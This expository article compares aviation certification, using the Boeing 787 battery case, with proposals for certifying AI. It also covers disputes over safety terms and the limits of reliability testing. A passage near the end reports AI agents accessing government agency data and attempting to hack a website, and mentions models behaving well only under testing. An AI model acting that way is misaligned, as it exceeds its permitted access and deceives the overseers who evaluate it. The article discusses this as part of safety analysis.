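# Certification and shared safety terminology for safety-critical AI systems

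## How aviation controls dangerous technology

Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a product meets stated safety requirements. Governments require it for many machines whose failure can kill people, such as airliners, pacemakers and nuclear reactors, usually before anyone may use them. Engineers and regulators in these industries also share a fixed vocabulary for danger, the people who run the machines often need licences, and an independent investigator tries to find out why when something goes wrong. Several researchers and policy organisations have proposed similar treatment for artificial intelligence, using civil aviation as their example.

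The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in Europe. The Boeing 787, a long-haul airliner, is a useful example of how their system works from beginning to end, partly because a battery in one 787 caught fire within sixteen months of the first delivery.

### One aircraft, from application to accident report

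Boeing applied for a type certificate for the 787, which is the regulator's approval of an aircraft's design, on March 28, 2003. Boeing and the FAA first had to settle which rules the design would have to meet. The FAA calls these rules the certification basis in *How it Works* (2026). For most of an aircraft they come from existing regulations, but the 787's batteries were an exception. In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA's Seattle office that it intended to use lithium-ion cells, and the 787 was likely to be the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable batteries of that kind. According to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the FAA found that its battery rules did not cover several ways in which such cells can fail, so in 2007 it issued nine extra requirements, called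 "special conditions", for this battery on this aircraft.

The manufacturer also writes a plan explaining how it will show compliance with each rule, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the regulator has to agree to it. Boeing then gathered the evidence with its suppliers. It had hired the French company Thales to design part of the electrical system, and Thales had hired GS Yuasa of Kyoto to design and make the battery. Much of the evidence was in a safety assessment, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail, work out what each would do to the aircraft and estimate how often each will happen.

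Boeing based its estimate for the battery on about 14,000 industrial cells that GS Yuasa had made by a similar process, none of which had failed. It calculated that a cell would vent (burst its seal and release gas or smoke) about once in 10 million flight hours. GS Yuasa had also driven a steel nail through one cell of a preproduction battery to cause a short circuit. That cell smoked, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent, so Boeing concluded that a short circuit would stay inside one cell.

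Flight testing of the Boeing 787 began in December 2009. Six test aircraft flew more than 4,645 hours, about a quarter of them with FAA crews, and FAA specialists logged over 200,000 hours, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Production of Boeing 787 Dreamliner* (2011). Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA made some of the findings, but only the FAA could issue the certificate. The FAA issued it on August 26, 2011, almost eight and a half years after the application. Certifying a new type normally takes five to nine years, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*. Boeing (2011) announced that the certificate verified the aircraft's compliance with "all federal regulations".

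On the same day, Boeing received a production certificate for the 787. The type certificate approves a design, while the production certificate approves a factory's ability to build copies of it. Before granting a production certificate, the FAA audits the manufacturer's organisation, facilities and quality system. The FAA's *Production Certificates* states that the holder can get an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds without further proof. This third certificate covers a single aircraft. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, an airworthiness approval certifies that the aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

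Pilots also need approval to fly a specific type of aircraft. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board (FSB)* describes the panel of operations specialists that the agency convenes while an aircraft is being certified. The manufacturer proposes a training course, and the panel tests it on pilots who have never trained on the new aircraft. US, European and Canadian regulators evaluated Boeing's courses for the 787 together in the summer of 2010. Transport Canada's *Boeing 787 (B-787)* (2018) lists a full 20-day course, a 13-day course for pilots of certain older Boeings, and a 5-day course for pilots of the closely related 777. The FAA's *Common Pilot Type Rating between the B-777 and B-787* (2011) reminded airlines that 777 pilots still had to take the short course and pass a check before flying the 787.

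After delivery, the operator, usually an airline, takes over most of the responsibility for daily safety, and its own or contracted mechanics maintain the aircraft. On January 7, 2013, a Japan Airlines mechanic in Boston opened the rear equipment bay of a parked 787 and found heavy smoke and two small flames coming from a battery. The aircraft had flown for 169 hours. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight. The crew made an emergency landing, and nobody died in either event.

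The 787 fleet had by then flown fewer than 52,000 hours. At Boeing's estimated rate, the expected number of ventings in that time was about 0.005, and the chance of two or more was roughly 1 in 74,000 if failures were independent. The estimated rate was almost certainly too low, by a factor in the hundreds.

The FAA responded with an airworthiness directive, a mandatory fix. It can issue one when it finds an unsafe condition likely to exist in other products of the same design. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, an operator who has not complied breaks the law on every flight. An emergency directive on January 16 grounded the 787s in the US fleet (a single airline had six), and other countries' authorities did the same. In April a second directive let them fly again once operators had fitted redesigned batteries, new chargers, a sealed steel enclosure and a duct to carry smoke out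 of the aircraft. Operators also had to change their maintenance programmes to cover the new parts.

The NTSB is independent of the FAA, does not assign blame and can only recommend changes. Its investigation lasted until November 2014, when it reported that a short circuit inside one cell had started a runaway rise in temperature, which had spread to the other seven cells. It found that the incident happened because Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA had not noticed. In its assessment, Boeing had assumed, without saying so or justifying it, that a short circuit would affect only one cell. The nail test had not used the final battery or the harshest conditions. The FAA had never audited GS Yuasa's factory before the fire, because its Seattle office regarded the battery as a redundant system and therefore not critical. Among other things, the NTSB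 recommended that the FAA convene independent experts early whenever a manufacturer wants to certify new technology.

A joint FAA and Boeing review in March 2014 was more favorable, finding the aircraft "soundly designed". Both views have some merit. Thousands of other parts went through the same process without comparable trouble, and the grounding came nine days after the first fire. But certification failed where the technology was newest and the regulator had the least experience, which is important for anyone who wants to apply the process to AI.

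### Laws, standards and means of compliance

Aviation separates three kinds of document that people outside the industry tend to confuse. One is a law, which states a result that the manufacturer must achieve. For aircraft systems, the central US provision, which CustomsMobile reproduces, is that each catastrophic failure condition "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure". A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and its occupants, graded by severity. The provision applies to both hydraulic pumps and computers, and does not specify how to build either.

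A standard is a technical document, usually written by an industry committee, that describes good practice in detail. The three that matter most for large aircraft are ARP4754A and ARP4761, for safety engineering and analysis, and DO-178C, for software, according to *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, a paper by four NASA researchers and Frank McCormick, who is retired from the firm Certification Services. None of these standards has legal force of its own.

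A means of compliance is a method that the authority accepts for showing that a requirement is met. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the rules on software. A manufacturer that chooses DO-178C has to follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *FAQ n.19117* explains that, in Europe, an applicant who follows a published means of compliance is presumed to have met the requirement, while one who proposes an alternative has to supply evidence that it works.

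This arrangement lets engineers update their methods without waiting for a change in the law, although the methods can still lag badly. For the 787, Boeing told the FAA it was using a draft circular on safety assessment that an advisory committee had finished in 2002 but the FAA had not issued. The NTSB found that Boeing's analysis of the battery did not appear consistent with the draft, and that neither Boeing's reviewers nor the FAA's had caught the gap. The FAA published its current circular on the subject, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), twenty-two years after the committee finished its draft.

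Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* that the FAA's legal powers already extend to AI on board aircraft and in air traffic control. They found gaps in areas such as software assurance, testing, training and pilot licensing. Much of what the FAA lacked in 2024 was an agreed way for applicants to show compliance.

### Components that learn from data

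Aviation's software methods developed around rules that people write. An engineer states a requirement, a programmer writes code to meet it, and a reviewer can trace a line of code back to its requirement. Tests then check that the software meets every requirement and that every part of the code has been run.

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Its developers choose a general-purpose mathematical function, today usually a neural network, that contains a large number of adjustable values called parameters. They collect examples of inputs paired with correct outputs, and a training program adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs come close to the correct ones. In a simple case, with $N$ examples, the program looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average squared error small:

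$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ the correct output for it, and $f_\theta(x_i)$ the output that the network produces.

One example is a landing aid that uses a camera. Many runways lack the radio beams that guide aircraft down in poor visibility, and a camera in the nose could offer a substitute or a cross-check. The aid finds the runway in each image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway, its height, and its offset to the left or right of the centreline.

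Once the aid has found the runway's edges in the image, ordinary software can do the rest with geometry. If the runway is 45 metres wide and the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the runway appears 2,000 × 45 / 3,000 = 30 pixels wide from 3,000 metres away. The aid can reverse this calculation to get the distance from the width. At that distance, an error of one pixel in the width shifts the estimate by about 100 metres, so the aid needs to find the edges accurately.

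It is hard to write rules for finding a runway in an image. A programmer could tell the computer to look for two straight, bright lines that converge towards the horizon, but would then need exceptions for glare, rain, worn paint, shadows and the road beside the airfield. With a learned component, developers instead gather many thousands of images in which they already know where the runway is and train a network on them, without writing down what a runway looks like. The network may well outperform the handwritten rules, but it consists of a very large set of numbers that a reviewer cannot match one by one to requirements.

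The formula above also covers only the $N$ examples. It puts no limit on the error for an image unlike any of them, such as a runway under fresh snow, and the network will still output a position for that image unless the designers add a check. The 787's battery estimate had a related weakness because it came from cells in industrial service, and GS Yuasa's analysis did not examine whether conditions there resembled those on an aircraft.

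### The case for copying aviation, and a first caution

Those who recommend aviation as a model start from its safety record. Higgins (2025), in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. Higgins does not give the period or unit for this number, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. Fatal accidents still happen. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Stratospheric safety standards*, which reports on a proposal to regulate medical AI along aviation's lines, cites a 2022 airline industry estimate that, worldwide, a person would have to fly every day for an average of 25,214 years to be in a fatal accident.

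Higgins, who studies air safety at the University of North Dakota, credits much of aviation's safety to shared data. In 1997 US airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and agreed not to compete on safety. Analysts now study recordings from ordinary flights to spot problems such as runway approaches that are becoming too fast, and staff can report problems anonymously without fear of punishment. Higgins says AI companies still work on safety separately and mostly after something has gone wrong. Higgins proposes a similar joint body for AI, and a button in every AI product that sends it reports of unsafe output. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) also proposes compulsory training, standard procedures, and separate licences for people who build AI and people who operate it.

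Both proposals concentrate on people and information and give little attention to an authority's approval of the product before use. That step took Boeing more than eight years and is probably the hardest part to transfer to AI.

The record also took a long time to build. Higgins counts about 185,000 deaths in more than 89,000 civil aviation accidents since the Wright brothers' first flights, and for most of that history the industry learned by investigating crashes. Warning systems for landing gear came after pilots had landed with the wheels up. Modern training in cockpit teamwork followed a 1978 crash in Portland that killed ten people after the crew failed to make clear to the captain that fuel was running out.

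McCormick and colleagues describe the same history as a series of engineering ideas that each turned out to be insufficient. Early designers tried to make parts that would not break. When that proved impossible, they added spares, such as a second and third engine. Then they found that one event can disable all the spares together. On one airliner, an overflowing galley sink flooded all four generator control units, which sat close together beneath it. Written standards now call for engineers to look for such common causes, but McCormick and colleagues argue that safety also depends on practitioners who have spent careers studying how aircraft fail.

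The World Economic Forum hopes that AI developers can learn from aviation's disasters instead of waiting for their own. That seems right for habits such as reporting mistakes openly. It is much less clear for technical judgement, since nobody has spent a career studying how landing aids that use machine learning fail in service. McCormick and colleagues recommend introducing new technology in small steps, starting where a failure would hurt few people. One of their examples is a pilotless crop sprayer over a field that the operator keeps clear of people.

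## Agreeing on what the safety words mean

Introducing a technology in small steps works only if people can tell how the last step went, which requires them to agree on what their words mean. Suppose a regulator asks the maker of the pilotless crop sprayer to report every "incident", and the maker takes this to mean events in which somebody got hurt. The regulator will never hear about the ten times the sprayer left its field and came back. The same problem arises with a limit on "risk" if the two sides calculate risk differently, and with a "safety" test, which might measure how rarely a machine injures people or how often a chatbot refuses to help make a bomb.

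Aviation settled most of its safety vocabulary decades ago, but people who work on AI still disagree about theirs. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was still no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025.

### Hazards, risks and incidents

Several fields have definitions that could be used for AI. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets them for aviation worldwide. For cars, ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken. US weapons programmes use the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), whose definition of a hazard also appears in the *System Safety* entry in SEBoK, an online handbook for systems engineers. *Defining AI Incidents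 and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, proposes definitions for AI in general, based on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws.

| Field | Hazard | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | A condition or object that could cause or contribute to an accident or incident | The predicted probability and severity of a hazard's consequences | A state in which risks are under control and at an acceptable level |
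| Road vehicles | A potential source of harm, from a malfunction or a functional insufficiency | The probability of harm combined with its severity | Absence of unreasonable risk |
| US military | An actual or possible condition that could lead to a mishap | The severity of a mishap combined with its probability | Freedom from conditions that can cause harm |
| AI (OECD) | An event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an AI incident | A function of probability and severity | Not one of the five defined terms |

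The definitions of risk nearly agree, but another common one conflicts with them. ISO's *Risk management — Vocabulary* (2022), which covers risks that organisations face, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. By that definition, the chance that a landing aid sells better than forecast is a risk to its maker. The maker could also buy insurance and truthfully report that its risk had fallen, although passengers were in as much danger as before.

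The disagreement over "hazard" causes more trouble in practice. Safety engineers distinguish a hazard from its causes and consequences. The Department of Defense calls a mechanism that triggers a hazard a "causal factor". If the landing aid's network puts the runway in the wrong place, that is a causal factor. The hazard is an aircraft below its safe approach path, and the mishap is a crash. Engineers can address each of these separately, for example with better training data, an independent altitude warning and fire crews at the airport. Perset and Aranda use "AI hazard" much more broadly, to cover malfunctions, near misses, risks, and elements of a system's design, training and surroundings. That may be good enough for a policymaker who wants to hear about anything worrying, but an engineer would have to sort these into causes, hazards and consequences before using the list.

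"Incident" has almost opposite meanings in aviation and in the OECD's AI definitions. In aviation, an accident is an occurrence in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft goes missing or has major damage. An incident is a lesser occurrence that affected safety or could have. The NTSB classed the 787 battery fire in Boston as an incident. Under the OECD's definitions, an AI incident requires actual harm, and a near miss counts as a hazard. The working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* covers both harmful events and near misses.

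Suppose a fleet has 2 events that seriously injure someone and 40 near misses in one year. Under aviation's terms, these would be 2 accidents and 40 incidents. Under the OECD's terms, they would be 2 incidents and 40 hazards, and under the broader working definition, they would be 42 incidents. Someone comparing the incident totals could conclude that one fleet was 21 times as dangerous as another with the same history.

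These fields also disagree about what counts as harm. ISO 26262 covers only injury to people and damage to their health. The US military adds damage to equipment, property and the environment. The OECD's list is much broader and includes violations of human rights and intellectual property law, psychological harm and damage to reputations. Under this definition, a company that infringes copyright while training a model could cause an AI incident before anyone has used the model. Perset and Aranda therefore grade incidents by severity. A serious incident involves death or comparable damage, and an AI disaster disrupts a community so badly that the community may be unable to cope.

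The OECD experts deliberated for more than 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's website. They wanted regulators in different countries to share reference points, but left each country free to decide which incidents and hazards to address. That freedom probably made agreement possible, but it also means national totals may still not be comparable.

Even within aviation, the term "failure" fits neural networks poorly. The FAA's current circular on safety assessment treats a failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to function as intended, and it excludes design errors. This suits pumps and wires, which work until they break or wear out. If a network outputs the wrong position for a snowy runway, nothing in it has changed since it left the factory, so it has not failed under this definition. Carmakers had the same difficulty with cameras and radar.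 ISO 26262 dealt with malfunctions, so ISO published a separate standard for "functional insufficiencies", meaning shortcomings in what designers specified or in how well the system performs.

A few engineering terms cover most needs for AI systems that can physically hurt people. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. Risk is the severity of a possible harm combined with its probability. An accident is an event in which serious harm occurred, and a near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. Anyone who writes "incident" in a rule needs to say whether it includes near misses.

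### Names for the technology

Aviation's standards bodies first took on the simpler task of agreeing on names for the kinds of AI. In December 2024, the engineering society SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a 25-page taxonomy numbered AIR6987 and ER-027. It classifies the AI techniques that engineers might use in aircraft and air traffic systems, concentrating on supervised learning, the method used to train the landing aid. It expressly leaves out guidance, objectives and safety considerations.

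In EUROCAE's announcement (2024), SAE's David Alexander called a common language "an essential step" and expected the committee to finish a document on the development process in 2025. Defining terms first was sensible, since people who disagree about evidence can still agree on what a neural network is. But the taxonomy gives an applicant limited help, because a manufacturer and a regulator could both classify the landing aid as supervised learning and still disagree about whether a wrong distance was an incident.

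The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned AI", which developers train and then freeze before use, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service. The regulator can assess each version of a learned component before anyone flies with it. Learning AI has no fixed version to assess, and the FAA regards it as a research topic. Some experts call the two "off-line" and "on-line" learning, but the FAA avoided those terms because other people could think they refer to an internet connection.

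Terms are sometimes chosen for political reasons. On September 22, 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that US government documents would say "super intelligence" instead. The same day, a State Department official told the bureau responsible for international organisations to change the term in all its documents and positions, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that an October cable extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records. American diplomats now use a different term from the one in American statutes for the same technology. Researchers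 had also long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a diplomat who proposes a limit on super intelligence could now mean either those systems or any AI, including a neural network in an aircraft landing aid.

### Levels of automation

Engineers often summarise an automated system with a single number. The best-known scale is SAE J3016, which grades driving automation from 0 to 5. EASA (2026) has its own scale for AI in aviation, from 0 to 3.

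| Level | Driving automation (SAE J3016) | AI in aviation (EASA) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person drives; the car may give warnings or intervene briefly | AI gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | The car either steers or controls its speed; the driver does the rest | AI helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | The car does both; the driver watches the road throughout | AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
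| 3 | The car drives in stated conditions; a person takes over on request | AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time |
| 4 | The car drives in stated conditions and needs nobody to take over | |
| 5 | The car drives wherever a person could | |

The scales for cars and aircraft roughly agree at Level 2 but differ above it. A Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over driving, while a Level 3 aircraft system may have nobody supervising it, making it closer to a Level 4 car.

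Both scales describe how people and machines divide the work, not how dangerous the system is. If the landing aid only displays a distance, it is at EASA's Level 1, but a wrong distance in thick cloud could kill everyone on board. Aviation accounts for this danger through the assurance level, which depends on the worst effect of a component's failure. A low automation level is therefore a poor reason for lighter scrutiny. EASA also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

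### The FAA's advice against personification

The FAA released its first artificial intelligence roadmap in August 2024 (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). One of the roadmap's seven principles is to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human".

Calling software a "copilot" can mislead in two ways. The name suggests that the software itself carries some of the responsibility for its tasks, but when software takes over a task from a pilot, responsibility moves to the people who designed it. A human name also encourages pilots to expect human mistakes, which makes it harder for them to understand how their equipment malfunctions. A tired colleague usually shows signs of tiredness and will think again if asked, whereas a network may be accurate on a thousand approaches and half a kilometre out on the next, and a pilot cannot reason with it.

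The FAA therefore writes that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot or part of crew resource management, aviation's term for cockpit teamwork. The agency also avoids writing about "trust" in AI. But EASA, its European counterpart, calls its whole approach an "AI trustworthiness framework", describes Level 2 as cooperation or collaboration between humans and AI, and uses the phrase "human-AI teaming". A manufacturer that sells in both markets will have to describe the same component in both ways.

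The FAA seems clearly right about a landing aid, since calling it a teammate doesn't make anything about the device clearer. The advice is harder to follow for AI agents that converse and carry out long tasks, because "it tried to get around the restriction" may be the shortest accurate description of what such an agent did. The FAA's point about responsibility still holds, because a company built the agent and has to answer for it.

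### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Engineering definitions of safety concern what a system does to the people and things around it. For example, SEBoK's *Safety (glossary)* (2025) gives a 1998 standard's definition of safety as the expectation that a system, under defined conditions, does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.

AI developers often use "safe" to describe properties of the model itself. They may call a chatbot safe because it refuses harmful requests, or because it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend. A chatbot could have both properties and still give a nurse the wrong dose of a drug. The standard vocabulary for AI is little help here, because the section on trustworthiness in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) has parts on robustness, reliability,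 resilience, controllability and several other properties, but none on safety.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that this difference does damage. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry. They accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", or replacing established safety methods and terms with vague alternatives. They focus on three terms.

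The first term is "safety". Khlaaf and Myers West take its proper meaning, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", from an international guide for standards writers. This definition can only apply to a particular system in a particular use, whereas alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities concern a model in general. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where a regulator certifies one aircraft design against specific rules and has no procedure for certifying vehicles in general.

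A "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Somebody first has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the safety case then shows that the system stays within that limit. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reversed this order by describing a robustness target that the company would set on the basis of a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to safety cases for claims like a model not causing a "large-scale catastrophe", because the developers neither define the phrase nor give a number. In industrial safety, by contrast, a protective function at the strictest of four standard levels may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it has to act.

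Khlaaf and Myers West's other example is "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the word to mean probing a model until it produces harmful output. Khlaaf and Myers West think the nearest engineering equivalent is stress-testing. Because the probing isn't designed around a particular use, it cannot show that a system meets the safety requirements of any one use.

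They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War, to connect these words to weaker standards in defence. Starr held that in a democracy experts measure risks, while society decides which ones to accept. No society has yet made that decision for AI, so they argue that developers have made it themselves, using a race with China and speculative catastrophes to justify lower standards. Familiar engineering terms then give military officials the impression that systems meet established standards, and officials may approve ones that fall well short. Since military and civilian standards influence each other, the lower standard could later spread to power grids and policing. Their main institutional example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group on generative AI, which evaluated models' capabilities instead of starting from traditional safety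 practice. Its work led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

The criticism of the terms is largely persuasive. A safety case that sets its own target is a weak check on the company that writes it. The evidence that loose language led to hasty adoption in defence is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West document both the language and the haste, but they do not identify an official who approved a system because of a misleading word, and fear of China could have caused the same haste whatever terms were used. The traditional military terms are also less strict than they sound. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so an official can accept a dangerous system while using every established term correctly.

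There is also a case for new terms, because traditional safety analysis was not designed for a component that might behave well because it is being tested. In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West treated claims about models undermining their developers' safety measures as speculative. In September 2026 Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. People who investigate such events need a term for an agent that pursues something its developers did not intend, and "misalignment" is a reasonable one. Khlaaf and Myers West's definition of safety can accommodate it, since it includes hazards that arise from "the system intent itself". Misalignment would then be one cause of hazards among many, alongside metal fatigue and bad training data. Carmakers did much the same when they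 added "functional insufficiency" without changing the older meanings of hazard, harm and risk. But if safety is defined as alignment, every other cause of hazards is overlooked.

### One wrong output in three vocabularies

Suppose an aircraft is 3,000 metres from a runway 45 metres wide, and ploughs have cleared the snow from a strip 54 metres wide. The landing aid's network outputs the edges of the cleared strip instead of the runway's. With a camera focal length of 2,000 pixels, those edges are 2,000 × 54 / 3,000 = 36 pixels apart in the image, so the aid calculates a distance of 2,000 × 45 / 36 = 2,500 metres. On a normal three-degree descent, the aircraft should be about 157 metres up at the true distance and 131 metres up at the false one. The pilots are at the correct height, but the aid shows them as 26 metres too high, so they start to descend faster. They then notice a conflicting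 reading on another instrument, break off the approach and land safely on the second attempt.

In aviation terms this is an incident, and more precisely a near miss. The failure condition is misleading guidance close to the ground. Engineers would probably classify it as catastrophic or hazardous, the top two of the FAA's five severity classes (the others are major, minor and no safety effect). Newcomers may not realize that "hazardous" here is a grade of severity. The manufacturer has to find out whether other aircraft are affected. They almost certainly are, because every copy of the same network gives the same output for the same image. The FAA can then order a fix for the whole fleet without waiting for a crash.

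Under the OECD's definitions, this flight involved a serious AI hazard rather than an AI incident, because deaths could plausibly have followed but nobody was harmed. The definitions impose no duties, so any required response depends on national law. A country that requires reports only of AI incidents would receive no report of this flight.

A developer that uses "safety" to mean refusals and alignment would count this output as an ordinary error rather than a safety event, because nobody made a forbidden request and the network did not pursue an unintended goal. In a test set of 20,000 runway images, one more error lowers the measured accuracy by 0.005 percentage points. The team might add pictures of ploughed runways to the next round of training, but its definition of safety would not require it to warn an airline flying to the same airport that evening.

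## Setting the required level of safety and what testing can prove

Aviation has no single accuracy that every component must reach. If a landing aid gives one wrong position in 20,000 runway images, that error might be harmless or disqualifying, depending on what pilots use the aid for. Manufacturers therefore start with the harm a component could do and work out how accurate it must be. The FAA's circular on safety assessment explains this process for newcomers.

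Engineers first list everything the aircraft and its systems have to do, such as slowing down after touchdown or showing the crew their height. For each function, they work out what would happen if it stopped, worked only in part, or gave a wrong result that nobody noticed. They grade each of these failure conditions by severity, which determines how rare the condition must be. They then give the components involved an assurance level, which sets how rigorously those components must be developed.

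| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About $10^{-9}$ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About $10^{-7}$ | B |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | About $10^{-5}$ | C |
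| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About $10^{-3}$ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

For hardware, engineers usually reach the smallest of these numbers by multiplication. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if a main part and its backup have both failed. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup is already broken, the main part can be allowed to fail once in a million hours, because $10^{-3}\times10^{-6}=10^{-9}$. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, so engineers also have to look for shared causes like the overflowing galley sink.

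### The origin of the one-in-a-billion limit

The limit for catastrophic failure conditions dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. Britain's aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. It concluded that all such faults together should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible fault was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

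$$10^{-6}\times 0.1\times\frac{1}{100}=10^{-9}$$

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and has kept the values since. All three inputs were rough, and the number 100 was mainly a convenience. The FAA says it keeps the values because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. It adds that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated probability of $10^{-9}$ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

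The limit is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) puts the chance of at least one such failure at about 10% for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, the same fleet would have about ten such failures on average over that period.

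### The landing aid at two assurance levels

Suppose the landing aid only displays a distance, and pilots may use it only in clear weather, when they can see the runway. If the display goes blank, they lose very little. If it shows a wrong distance, they should notice that it conflicts with what they see and ignore it, which slightly increases their workload. A failure with these effects is a minor failure condition, so the aid would be at level D.

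That grade depends on pilots noticing such errors. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Enhanced Vision System, Enhanced Flight Vision System* (2025), its guidance on sensor-based displays for landing, asks manufacturers to show that pilots detect them in time. If some pilots in a simulator followed the wrong distance down, as the crew did at the ploughed runway, the grade would have to rise.

Now suppose the same aid, with the same network, is the only guidance to touchdown in thick fog. A blank display would force the crew to abandon the landing, which is serious but usually survivable. A believable wrong position could put the aircraft into the ground beside the runway. This is a catastrophic failure condition, so the aid needs level A and a limit of $10^{-9}$. The design also breaks the rule against single failures, since one misaligned camera could cause the crash. The regulator would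 have to refuse the design until the manufacturer added an independent source of guidance, however reliable the camera was.

For systems that pilots use to land in poor visibility, the FAA also does not let applicants reduce a failure's calculated probability to account for how few landings are made in such weather. It requires at least level B for these systems, assuming that the crew can check for itself that the approach is safe. A network that interprets the image for the crew weakens that assumption. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) assumes level A for its example, an AI system that lines an aircraft up with the runway.

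### What failure-free testing shows

The obvious way to show that a failure is rare is to run the system for a long time and see whether it happens. Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. If the true rate were high enough to make this probability less than 5%, a test without failures would be a surprising result. The highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is therefore given by

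$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

To show a rate below $10^{-9}$, $T$ has to be about 3 billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years, and 1,000 aircraft would need 342 years. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

If a particular failure never occurred in the 787's roughly 4,645 hours of test flights, those flights showed only that its rate was below about 1 in 1,500 hours. Testing works much better for less severe failure conditions. A major one needs 300,000 hours, which 100 test rigs could complete in about four months. (Makers of self-driving cars face the same arithmetic in miles.)

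*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) reached the same conclusion and examined the ways around it. One is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate from how quickly the program improves. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to failure data from six programs and extended it to a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight. The first program would have reached this after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would have taken about 340,000 years. Common bugs appear early and rare ones remain, so each successive bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

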